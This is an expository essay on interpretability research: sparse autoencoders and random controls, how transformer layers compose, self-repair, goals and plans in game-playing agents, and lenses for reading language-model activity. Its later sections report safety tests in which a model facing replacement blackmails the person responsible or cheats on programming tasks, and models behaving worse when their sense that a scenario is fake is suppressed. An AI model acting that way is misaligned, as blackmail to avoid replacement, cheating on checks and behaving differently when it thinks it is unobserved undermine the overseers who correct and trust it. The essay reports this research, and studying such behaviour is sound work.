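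In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on many more datasets. SAEs sometimes beat ordinary methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods gave no consistent improvement. Researchers could also find flaws in the data with simpler methods, such as running a probe over ordinary text and reading the passages with the highest scores. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a summary of the same work, warns that better reconstruction, which most new designs had aimed for, may not make an SAE more useful.

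Some evidence favors SAEs. Smith and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which SAEs had a slight advantage at detecting misuse of biology when the detector used each dictionary item's strongest activity anywhere in the prompt. They suspect that a more flexible probe would match it. They also report that a newer design, the Matryoshka SAE, substantially reduced absorption, which suggests that some of the anomalies come from particular designs and can be fixed.

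### Random networks and random dictionaries

SAEs can also look successful when there is little to find. Méloux and colleagues, who use the dead salmon as a warning, ran a simple equivalent. They gave 300 film reviews to a BERT with entirely random weights and found activity that correlated with whether a review was positive. A probe also predicted this better than chance. At the usual 5 percent threshold, 1,000 comparisons would produce about 50 false discoveries on average. Standard corrections remove those, but the probe's success is harder to dismiss, because random weights still pass on information about the words. Probes therefore need a random-network control as much as SAEs do.

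In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on models from Pythia, an open family of language models, and on copies with random weights. A language model described each item in an SAE's dictionary, then used the description to pick out examples that activated the item. In the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), scores on this test overlapped for the trained and random versions. When the researchers gave every word a new random vector each time it appeared, the scores fell to about chance.

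That last control suggests that the high scores come from items that respond to single words. A random network still treats the same word in roughly the same way each time, so an SAE can find an item that responds only to "nature", which is very easy to describe. In the trained models, but not the random ones, items in later layers responded to a wider range of words. When Bricken and colleagues shuffled their small model's weights in 2023, they similarly found that many items responded to single words, and they couldn't make sense of most of the others. Training does produce something more abstract, then, but a dictionary doesn't score higher on the usual measure for finding it.

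In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized the dictionary instead of the model. They first ran a harder version of Olshausen and Field's test, in which the true features are known. They made artificial 100-dimensional vectors, each the sum of about 20 features from a set of 3,200. When all features were equally common, one popular design accounted for 67 percent of the variation but recovered only 3 features, while the TopK design recovered 99.9 percent of the features. When some features were much rarer than others, as they probably are in language, TopK recovered 43 percent and the other designs 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them common features.

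They then trained SAEs on real language models while holding some of the parts at or near their random starting values.

| Test | Ordinary SAE | SAE with restricted random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Variation accounted for | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a few items | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results are less damaging to SAEs than they look. The closest matches came mainly from a version that let each item's direction move as long as its cosine with the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. An item can then become 0.8 times its random direction plus 0.6 times a real feature (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). That would be a large step towards the feature, because two random directions in a space with 2,304 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.02. When the researchers fixed the directions,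 the first score fell to 0.58 and the last to about 0.6. Learning the directions clearly helps, but a dictionary can get respectable scores without it. Among more than 70,000 items, some will match almost any concept by luck. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on SAEs.

### Ancestry, sparsity and weak tests

Very little in the SAE's loss is specific to vision. It contains no positions, edges or neighbouring pixels, and shuffling the numbers in every vector the same way would produce the same dictionary with its numbers shuffled to match. If the method suited only vision, it should work much better on image networks than on language models, but its results on image networks seem similarly mixed. It did find the missing curve detectors in InceptionV1. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) reports that in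 DINOv2, an image transformer, trained dictionaries reconstructed the activity better than dictionaries with random directions and needed fewer active items, 552 instead of 1,177 in one layer. But the paper is about carrying an experiment from one run's dictionary over to another's, which would hardly be a problem if the runs produced the same items.

SAE researchers lost an independent check when they adapted the method, though. Olshausen and Field trained their dictionary on photographs and then compared it with cells that had played no part in the training. An SAE learns from the activity of the network it is supposed to explain, and nobody has an independent list of that network's features to compare it with. The equivalent in neuroscience would be to train a dictionary on recordings from V1 and then treat its items as the real units of V1.

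The sparsity assumption causes some of the trouble. The sparsity penalty causes absorption and makes SAEs understate how active their items are. The sparsity of photographs also doesn't show that a network's internal activity is sparse. Text is sparse in one sense, since most words and topics are absent from any given sentence. Heap and colleagues point out that this is less true of chess, where a useful concept such as a fork need not be rare. SAEs distinguished trained networks from random ones much better in chess models than in language models. Text may already be so sparse that a dictionary can succeed without finding anything the network has learned.

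Sparsity also isn't enough to single out the right dictionary. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) used sentences in which the researchers knew the relevant concepts, such as "the subject is an actor". Ordinary SAEs and SAEs with an extra reward for matching these concepts both reconstructed the activity well, but the ordinary ones matched the concepts less closely. The usual training therefore failed to find a good sparse dictionary that existed.

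Weak testing probably did the most damage, because it let the other problems go unnoticed. For several years researchers compared designs by reconstruction, sparsity and how easily a language model could describe the dictionary items, but random controls score nearly as well as trained SAEs on some of these measures. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tests the benchmarks on SAEs with random or shuffled weights and on a perfect SAE built from the true features of artificial data. A benchmark is worth optimizing only if it ranks the perfect SAE well above the broken ones. Olshausen and Field had run simpler versions of such checks in 1996, so borrowing more from the vision work might have helped.

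A linear probe is usually a better tool than an SAE, on present evidence, for a concept that people can already label. SAEs are more promising for finding things that nobody thought to label, such as the question marks in DeepMind's data, but few of the tests have measured how often they find them.

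## Layers and composition in language models

Researchers use neurons, dictionary items and probes to describe what a network represents at one point in its processing. Hierarchical composition concerns how the network builds later representations from earlier ones. In InceptionV1, researchers could trace how the network combined edges into short lines and short lines into curves, one layer at a time. If language models work this way, early layers should represent simple things such as spelling, later layers should represent abstract things such as the point of an argument, and each layer should build on the one before.

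If this picture is right, removing a layer or swapping it with its neighbour should greatly reduce the model's performance. Hard problems should need more layers than easy ones, and a deeper model should have levels of abstraction that a shallower one lacks.

### Why the order can be loose

In a convolutional network like InceptionV1, each layer receives only what the layer below produces. If the input is h₀ and the first two layers compute f₁ and f₂, the result is

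f₂(f₁(h₀))

A transformer adds each layer's output to the residual stream instead, so after two layers the stream contains

h₀ + f₁(h₀) + f₂(h₀ + f₁(h₀))

The second layer can use the original input, the first layer's output, or both. If it doesn't use the first layer's output, the two layers effectively work in parallel, even though diagrams show one above the other.

Attention loosens the order further, because a model can compute something at one word and use the result many words later. How far a computation has progressed therefore depends on the position as well as the layer. But within a single pass, no layer can use a later layer's output, so steps that depend on one another must still happen in order.

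Like language models, some image networks, called residual networks, add each layer's output to a running total. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) cites experiments in which these networks kept working after researchers deleted a layer, while convolutional networks without a running total did not. InceptionV1, the network in which hierarchical composition looked so clear, has no running total, so its design enforced that composition.

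### Stages of inference

The best-known early evidence for an order across a language model's layers comes from BERT. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) trained probes for eight kinds of linguistic label and measured how much each additional layer improved the probes' scores. The labels followed the order the pipeline hypothesis predicts, with parts of speech first, then phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing).

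This order holds only on average. Information about syntax was concentrated in a few layers, but information about meaning was spread across nearly the whole network. Individual sentences could also break the order. Given "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes at first labelled Toronto as a city. In later layers, after identifying Toronto as the thing being "smoked", they relabelled it as an organisation, the sports team. A strict pipeline would have identified the type of entity before its role in the sentence.

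*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found a similar order in a Dutch model and a multilingual one, and again the information for each task was spread over several layers. Nouns and adjectives became harder to identify in later layers, which would be odd if each layer only added to what the earlier ones had established.

Later researchers looked for stages in models that predict the next token. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, proposed four, based on models with up to 6.9 billion parameters:

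1. In detokenization, the earliest layers join neighbouring tokens into words and names.
2. In feature engineering, the model builds up information about the context but makes little progress towards choosing the next token.
3. In prediction ensembling, which starts about halfway through, many neurons that each favour certain tokens combine to produce candidate predictions.
4. In residual sharpening, the last layers adjust the probabilities, mostly through neurons that suppress tokens.

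Part of the evidence comes from the logit lens, which converts the residual stream partway through the network directly into a prediction, skipping the remaining layers. These predictions stay far from the final one until about the middle of the network, then approach it quickly.

Only the first half of this sequence resembles the progression in vision models. An image classifier can end with its most abstract categories, but a language model has to end with a particular token, so its later layers turn abstract information back into concrete information. Someone who expected to find the most abstract features in the last layers would look in the wrong place. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark describe the boundaries between stages as fuzzy, and they averaged over many tokens, so the processing of any one token may look different.

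### From Dallas to Austin

Stages show roughly where things happen, but not how one step leads to another. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the steps for individual prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Its attribution graphs have nodes for the features active on one prompt and arrows showing how much each feature contributes to other features or to the answer.

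To make a graph, they first trained a second network to approximate the model's MLPs using 30 million learned features. For each prompt, they reused the original model's attention patterns and added error terms to correct for the second network's mistakes. They calculated how strongly the features affected one another, discarded the weak connections, and grouped features with related meanings by hand.

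Their introductory example asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model correctly answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate features that push the model to name a capital. Together, these lead to "Austin". The graph describes the second network, so the researchers tested it by changing the same features in the original model:

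| Change to the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | Texas features weaken, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress the "capital" features | Features for naming a capital weaken, but Texas features hardly change |
| Suppress the features for naming a capital | The model gives an answer that isn't a capital |
| Suppress the Texas features and activate California features | The model answers "Sacramento" |

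The swap in the last row is the best evidence. The California features came from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the Dallas prompt doesn't mention California. If the model had only memorized that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin", changing the intermediate state should not have produced the new state's capital. The model also has a shortcut that leads to "Austin" without the intermediate step, and both routes operate in parallel.

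This is composition, but of a different kind from the curve circuit, which combines short lines into a curve. Here the model looks up one fact and uses the result to look up another. Texas isn't made up of Dallas, nor is it a more complex or abstract idea. The lookups must happen in order, but later layers don't need to represent more complex things than earlier ones.

Chains can also run between positions. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a second line to rhyme with "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the line began. Changing these features could change the line's last word, but only at the line break. The researchers found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. An analysis of only the layers at the final word's position would have missed where the model chose the word.

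Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even in those the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The method takes attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why a head attended to "Dallas". The procedure also holds activity fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees some of the agreement between graphs and interventions. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in the model's actual answers, such as a switch to "Sacramento".

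### Skipping and swapping layers

Suppose one layer writes "Texas" when the residual stream contains "Dallas", and the next writes "Austin" when it contains "Texas" and "capital". If the two layers are swapped, the layer that writes "Austin" runs before "Texas" has been written, so "Austin" is never written. If a model relied heavily on such dependencies between neighbouring layers, almost any swap would severely damage its performance.

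Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, without retraining. The models typically kept 72 to 95 percent of their original prediction accuracy, and swapping did less harm than deleting. However, changing the first layer was catastrophic in every model, and moving the last layer ruined the Pythia models but not GPT-2.

Most neighbouring layers therefore don't depend closely on each other for most tokens. But ordinary text rarely requires a model to find the capital of the state containing a city, and the lost 5 to 28 percent could include many such cases. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, cite an earlier experiment in which removing half of a model's layers had little effect on a broad multiple-choice exam but a larger effect on mathematics, where one would most expect a model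 to need the results of earlier steps.

Csordás and colleagues therefore used mathematics problems to study Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed what each later layer added to the stream:

‖Δ − Δ′‖ / ‖Δ‖

Δ is the later layer's normal contribution, and Δ′ is its contribution after the skip. A value of 0 means the later layer made no use of the skipped one. Skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed later layers' contributions a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less and had almost no effect on the processing of later tokens. Layers in the second half still mattered for predicting the next token, but they seem to refine its probabilities mostly without building on one another's results.

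The researchers also compared two Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, by training a linear map from every layer of the smaller model to every layer of the larger one. Layers matched best at the same relative depth, so a layer a third of the way up one model resembled a layer a third of the way up the other. The larger model therefore seems to spread much the same computation over more layers. If it had used its extra layers for new levels of abstraction, its last layers should have had no good match in the smaller model. Tenney and colleagues had noticed a similar "stretching effect" between two sizes of BERT.

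Protein models, which process sequences of amino acids instead of words, show a similar pattern. In *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026), skipping later layers usually had little effect on the remaining computation, though this was less clear in one model, ESM3. This is further evidence that the loose order doesn't come from language itself.

### Depth and difficulty

A model might still keep its later layers in reserve for hard problems. To check, Csordás and colleagues calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance e:

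d = Σ l · e_l / Σ e_l

The score is the average layer number, weighted by how much each layer matters. If layers 10 and 30 matter equally and no others matter, the score is 20. If layer 30 matters three times as much as layer 10, the score is (10 + 90)/4 = 25. The score did not rise with the difficulty of a mathematics problem or with the number of facts a question required the model to combine, but the tests used only 20 examples at each level.

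Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found much the same in Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They define effective depth as the layer where a model switches from building new features to refining its prediction. By one measure, the switch came at a similar proportion of the model's depth in a 7-billion-parameter model (layer 17 of 28) and a 32-billion-parameter model (layer 43 of 64). That proportion hardly changed for harder tasks or for models trained to write out long chains of reasoning. But a measure based on the logit lens put the switch in the same 32-billion-parameter model at layer 60. The comparison between models may be sound, but the share of layers judged to be wasted depends heavily on the measure.

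*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) ran a more controlled experiment and found some evidence that models do use more layers on harder problems. The models were given short family stories. In the easiest, Michael has a son named John, John has a sister named Elizabeth, and the model has to say that Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. The hardest had ten such links. Every answer was a single token, so the model couldn't write out intermediate steps. Some of the larger models reached plausible answers several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference, but they were also bad at the task. Curth and colleagues suspect that earlier studies missed the effect because they defined difficulty more loosely and averaged over many tokens.

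They then trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on the stories. When they adjusted all the weights, correct answers to harder stories emerged in later layers, as expected from the visual picture. But these models lost their general ability to predict text, and they did worse on stories longer than any in their training. When the researchers made only limited changes to the attention weights, the models kept this ability and handled longer stories, but answers emerged at about the same depth regardless of story length. So a transformer can learn to use successive layers for successive steps. The need to predict all kinds of text with the same layers may be what usually prevents this.

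### Self-repair

Removing an earlier step in a language model to test whether a later one depends on it can give a misleading answer, because the rest of the network may partly make up for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) saw this in a 7-billion-parameter model answering factual questions. When they disabled attention layer 18, attention layer 20 began to contribute more to the correct answer. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might encourage backups.

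Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for individual attention heads on ordinary text. If a head's output directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit (the score that the model converts into a probability), but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has repaired 0.3. Repair was common but incomplete, and it varied so much from token to token that they doubted it had a single explanation. Possibly 30 percent of it comes from rescaling rather than from another component taking over. The model divides the residual stream by its overall size before making its prediction. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so what remains has a larger effect on the logits.

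In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that much of the remaining repair isn't a response to damage either. Suppose a neuron adds 4 to the score of the correct answer, and a later neuron always subtracts half of whatever the earlier one adds. Together they add 2. If the earlier neuron is removed, the later one subtracts nothing, so the score falls by 2 instead of 4. The later neuron follows the same rule before and after the removal, even though the smaller drop looks like a repair of half the damage.

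To test this, they gradually changed the strength of a signal in four models that were judging whether statements were true. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those counteracted it. A backup that switches on after a failure should do nothing until the signal gets weak enough. Lines fitted to the responses at three strengths also predicted the responses at strengths in between. The researchers had chosen components connected with words for truth and falsehood, so repair in other tasks may work differently.

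Whatever the mechanism, removing one part at a time can make important parts look unimportant. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads in GPT-2 small in two ways. Eight known backup heads came near the bottom when ranked by the effect of removing each head alone from the intact model, but near the top when ranked by how much their importance grew after the three main heads were removed. Each half of the mouse's motor-planning area had masked the other's importance in the same way.

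The problem may be smaller in larger models. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) tested models on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should be completed with "Mary". They disabled enough heads to remove 0.5 logits of direct support for the correct name. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters made up for the entire loss, but one with 12 billion recovered only about a quarter of it. The heads that suppress the correct answer were also much stronger in the smaller model, so it had more suppression to release, which fits Ahmad's account. However, this is only one task, and even the larger model is small by current standards.

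If Ahmad and colleagues are right, later layers depend on earlier ones, but often to suppress a signal. A researcher who expects hierarchical composition would look for later parts that build on earlier ones and overlook parts that oppose them.

### Short chains in a loose order

The Dallas experiment shows a later step using the result of an earlier one, while the skipping experiments suggest that most layers depend little on their neighbours. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) suggests how both could be true. It proposes that most layers do the same job in similar, slightly inaccurate ways, and that their errors partly cancel out. If the errors of ℓ layers are independent, the typical error of their average shrinks as 1/√ℓ. The loss grows with the square of the error, so the part of the loss due to limited depth should shrink as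 1/ℓ, halving when the number of layers doubles.

Liu and colleagues estimated the exponent from about 200 data points on one family of models and got 1.2 ± 0.3, which is consistent with the predicted value of 1. In one Pythia model, 99.6 percent of tokens changed by similar small amounts in each of the middle layers, and deeper models took smaller steps. They conclude that most layers don't each add a level of abstraction, though they can't exclude other processes that would produce the same pattern. They also think their results are compatible with a weaker kind of composition, in which layers could form groups with different functions and the averaging could happen within each group. For a prompt about the location of the Space Needle, they found an earlier group of layers that retrieves information about the building and a later group that extracts "Seattle".

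Groups of this kind would also explain the Dallas result. If several layers contribute to "Texas", deleting one of them or swapping two would change little, but suppressing the Texas features across all of them would remove the step. One could test this by deleting whole groups of layers and comparing the damage on prompts that require two steps with the damage on ordinary text.

The evidence therefore supports short causal chains and a broad order, in which language models assemble words and context in early layers and determine the output token in later ones. It doesn't support a hierarchy in which every layer builds more complex features from those of the layer below. For researchers, it is therefore usually more practical to start from one answer and trace back through the layers and positions that contributed to it than to start from the input. The result may apply only to similar prompts.

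The early vision work probably did lead people to wrongly expect a strict hierarchy. But that expectation seems to fail mainly because of the residual stream, not the change from images to text. If *Zoom In* had studied a residual image network instead of InceptionV1, researchers might have doubted the strict hierarchy before they studied language models.

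## Agents that act over many steps

The graph that led from Dallas to Austin explained one answer. But an agent may write tens of thousands of tokens before it finishes a task, and the model makes a separate pass for each one. The software usually samples each token from the model's probabilities, so the same starting text can lead to different runs.

An agent's memory is the growing text of its actions and their results. Attention can also draw on the model's activations at earlier tokens, but the text determines those activations, so anyone who has the text and the weights can reproduce them. When the text gets too long and the software replaces it with a summary, the agent loses whatever the summary leaves out.

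An agent's actions also determine much of what it reads next. A classifier's output doesn't change the photograph it was given, but an agent that opens the wrong file then reads that file, and its later choices depend on it. This affects interpreting a unit by the inputs that activate it most, because examples from an agent's runs show only the situations that the agent reached.

People also want to know what an agent was trying to do. An agent's goal shows in how its actions change with circumstances. For example, a driver who takes another road when the usual one is closed evidently has a destination. No single input shows a goal the way a drawing of a curve shows what activates a curve detector.

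### A video-game player

Researchers could apply vision methods most directly to agents that play video games, because these agents take images as input. But *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2018) points out that the current frame can't fully explain an agent's move if the agent worked out a ball's velocity from earlier frames.

Jacob Hilton, Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and colleagues avoided this problem in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020). They used reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards successful behaviour, to train a convolutional network to play CoinRun. In this game, a character dodges saws, enemies and lava to reach a coin at the end of a level. The network had no memory and saw one small image at a time, with the character's speed drawn in one corner.

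The network outputs probabilities for its next move and a "value", an estimate of future reward. Only the coin earns a reward, so the value is roughly the probability of finishing the level, reduced by 0.1 percent for each remaining step. If the agent is certain to finish in 100 steps, the value is about 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 0.90.

The researchers estimated how much each part of a hidden layer raised or lowered the value, and grouped the layer's channels into a few combinations. Several of these combinations detected coins, saws or enemies. The agent failed about one in 200 levels, and the researchers could usually see why. In one failure, an enemy passed in front of a saw while the character was in mid-air, and the agent had no memory, so it couldn't account for a saw it no longer saw.

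They then edited the weights to blind the agent to one hazard at a time, and ran each version on 10,000 levels:

| Version | Failed because of a saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blind to saws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blind to left-moving enemies | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

The labels correctly predicted how whole levels would end. But when the researchers made the saws invisible without editing the network, saws ended 32.2 percent of levels. The edit had therefore removed only about 40 percent of the agent's ability to avoid saws, so the network must also detect them in some other way.

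The researchers found readable features mainly in the third of five convolutional layers, which locates objects. CoinRun randomizes the layout of objects but not their appearance or the rules of the game. This suggested a "diversity hypothesis": people can usually read a network's features at some level, such as that of whole objects, when the training data vary enough at that level, and not otherwise. To test it, the team trained agents on different numbers of levels, and two researchers judged the features:

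| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% |

These figures are averages over two agents and, for the features, over both judges. The judges sometimes disagreed widely. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one accepted 52.5 percent of the features and the other 8.75 percent. The judges could also partly guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped once the trend looked clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

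Feature visualization failed almost completely on this agent. Beyond the first layer it produced featureless clouds of colour, and no adjustment helped, although real frames from the game did show what many combinations of channels detect. The researchers suspect that CoinRun requires so little visual skill that the network can rely on small pixel patterns, which behave unpredictably in other images. A leading vision method therefore failed on a convolutional image network, probably because the training images varied too little. If so, language models should have fairly readable features, because they train on extremely varied text.

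Researchers could interpret an agent's detectors and still not know its goal, because an agent can have an excellent coin detector without seeking coins. The coin in CoinRun is normally at the far right. When other researchers moved it, agents trained on normal levels often ran past it to the end of the level. They had learned something closer to "move right", which doesn't correspond to any object in the picture.

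### Goals in mazes and plans in Sokoban

In 2023 Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and colleagues looked directly for a goal in an agent that controlled a mouse in a maze. During training, the cheese had always been near the top right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner. The researchers found eleven channels in the agent's network that tracked the cheese's position, and they could partly control where the mouse went by altering the channels' activity. The network stored the position redundantly and seemed to pursue different goals in different mazes.

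Sokoban is a harder test because it requires planning. The player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one bad push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that had learned the game without any built-in planning procedure. They trained linear probes to predict which way the agent would later push a box off each square. Together, the predictions formed a route across the board. The route improved as the network ran more internal steps, and it grew both forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When the researchers wrote a different route into the network's activity, the agent usually followed it.

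Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues had reported in 2024 that the plan in a similar network predicted moves about 50 steps ahead. They also explained why the agent sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level: this gave the network more time to compute before it committed to a push. Looking for a detector behind each move would not have explained the circling.

The Sokoban studies are the best evidence that researchers can find an agent's plan inside its network and show that it guides behaviour over many steps. The researchers knew the rules of the game, so they knew what a plan would have to specify. The network's convolutional design, inherited from vision research, also helped, because its activity kept the layout of the board and a probe could check one square at a time. A language agent that repairs a program has no such board for a probe to check.

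### Averaging over a turn

The first obstacle with a language agent is the length of its runs. A sparse autoencoder that describes each token with 128 active items produces 12.8 million item activations for a run of 100,000 tokens, and that is for a single layer. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, reduced this number by averaging the residual stream over a whole turn of a conversation before training the autoencoder:

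x̄ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)/n

Suppose the first number in each vector reflects an enthusiastic tone and the second reflects the current word. The vectors (1, 3), (1, −3), (1, 2) and (1, −2) average to (1, 0), so the tone remains and the word-by-word detail cancels out.

In one example, which the researchers picked by hand, a chatbot wrongly answers that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary autoencoder's strongest items concerned digits and arithmetic, while the averaged one had an item for wrong answers to puzzles of this kind. A shorter account by Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, gives a systematic comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The model chose the averaged items as the better description of the turn 77 percent of the time. But when it had to use the items to identify the right turn from ten, it was correct 74 percent of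 the time with averaged items and 95 percent with ordinary ones.

Averaging also weakens brief events and hides their order. In a turn of a thousand tokens, one decisive token contributes a thousandth of the average. Whether an agent checked the backup before or after deleting the original may be all that matters, but if both happened in one turn, the average may hardly show the difference. Der and colleagues' turn-level attribution graphs are more promising for agents because they can link a feature in one turn to its effects in a later one. However, the autoencoders were trained on people's chats with chatbots, not on agents' work with tools.

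### Words a model is ready to say

Another Anthropic project drew on a theory of thought rather than on research into early vision. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s that the brain has a "global workspace", and the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache later developed an account of how neurons could produce one. In this theory, many specialized processes run in parallel without awareness. A few of their results at a time enter the workspace, where many other processes can use them. These are the results a person can report and reason with.

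*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) tests whether language models have something similar. The researchers take no position on whether models have experiences. To find contents that a model could put into words, they developed the Jacobian lens, which refines the logit lens. The logit lens wrongly assumes that middle layers represent things in the same directions as the last layer.

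The new lens measures how a small change in the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t would affect the final layer at that token and every later one. It averages this effect over many positions in a thousand texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all t′ ≥ t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here h is the residual stream. The ∂ expression is a Jacobian, a grid of numbers that gives the effect of each number in the earlier vector on each number in the later one. The second line applies the average Jacobian to the activity, rescales the result, and converts it into a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The tokens with the highest probabilities are those the activity tends to make the model output, now or later.

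Averaging over texts separates a direction that generally raises a word's score from one that raises it only in a particular text. Suppose a small push in one direction raises the score for "spider" by 2, 1 and 3 in three texts. The average is 2, so "spider" appears in the lens. If a push in another direction raises the score by 3 in one text but lowers it by 1 and 2 in the others, the average is 0 and "spider" doesn't appear.

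When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it just counted. The lens showed words in its middle layers that were not in the output, such as "thoughts" and "consciousness", and "halfway" and "done" as the count went on.

The researchers looked in the model for five properties that conscious access has in people. The model should be able to report the contents, keep them active when told to, use them for the intermediate steps of reasoning, and use them in many different tasks. The contents should also make up only a small part of all the processing. The lens selects for reportable contents by design, so only the other four properties are a real test, and the researchers report evidence for each. With these contents suppressed, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but did poorly at more complex reasoning.

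They also predicted that if a model reasons with things it might say, then training it in what it would say should change what it does. This prediction could easily have failed. To test it, they trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model's behaviour also improved in the same situations without an interruption, and suppressing the new contents largely reversed the improvement.

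For agents, the lens can show how a model assesses its situation. While a model read search results containing a prompt injection (instructions planted to hijack it), the lens showed that the model had recognized the injection as suspicious. In safety tests, the lens showed words that were missing from the output, such as "leverage" and "panic". It also showed "fake" and "fictional", and when the researchers suppressed these, models sometimes behaved badly in ways they otherwise had not.

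A list of words doesn't show how the concepts are related, though. "Delete" and "backup" could mean that an agent plans to delete the backup or has noticed that someone else did. Except in some extensions, the lens covers only concepts with a single token, and its results are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, reduced the noise by fitting separate averages to groups of similar activity and mostly discarding the groups that gave poor results.

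The comparison with the brain is also incomplete. In the brain theory, signals circulate between the workspace and separate processors, but a transformer has no obviously separate processors and no loops within a forward pass. An agent's loop runs through the text it writes and reads. The lens describes what is available at one moment, but a plan that lasts hundreds of steps has to be kept in that text or worked out again.

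### Emotion representations

Anthropic researchers found a similar limit in April 2026 when they studied how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and used its average activity on those stories to find a direction for each emotion. They then tested these directions in a scenario where the model, acting as an email assistant, learns that it will soon be replaced and has the means to blackmail the person responsible. Adding the desperation direction made blackmail more common, and adding the calm direction made it rarer. Adding the desperation direction also made the model more likely to cheat on programming tasks that it couldn't solve honestly.

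These directions affect what an agent does, while most descriptions of features don't establish any effect on behavior. That effect doesn't show that the model feels anything. The directions mostly reflected the emotion relevant to the current passage, including a fictional character's, rather than a lasting mood. If an agent seems desperate for an hour, it may be reacting afresh at each step to a record of repeated failure. To explain that behavior, a researcher would have to study the record as well as the model's internal activity.

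### Translating activity into English

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder with ordinary prose. They trained two modified copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives an activity vector h and writes a few paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to recover the vector. Training reduces the average error

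‖h − reconstructor(verbalizer(h))‖²

This formula does not require the text to be true or even readable. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries of the text that preceded each vector, and penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point. The finished systems accounted for 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activity.

The researchers tested the method on Claude Opus 4.6 with the rhyme about a carrot and a rabbit. At the line break, the verbalizer's text mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the text, along with related words, and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors. They then added the difference between the vectors to the model's activity. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time, so the text captured something that affects the output, though imperfectly.

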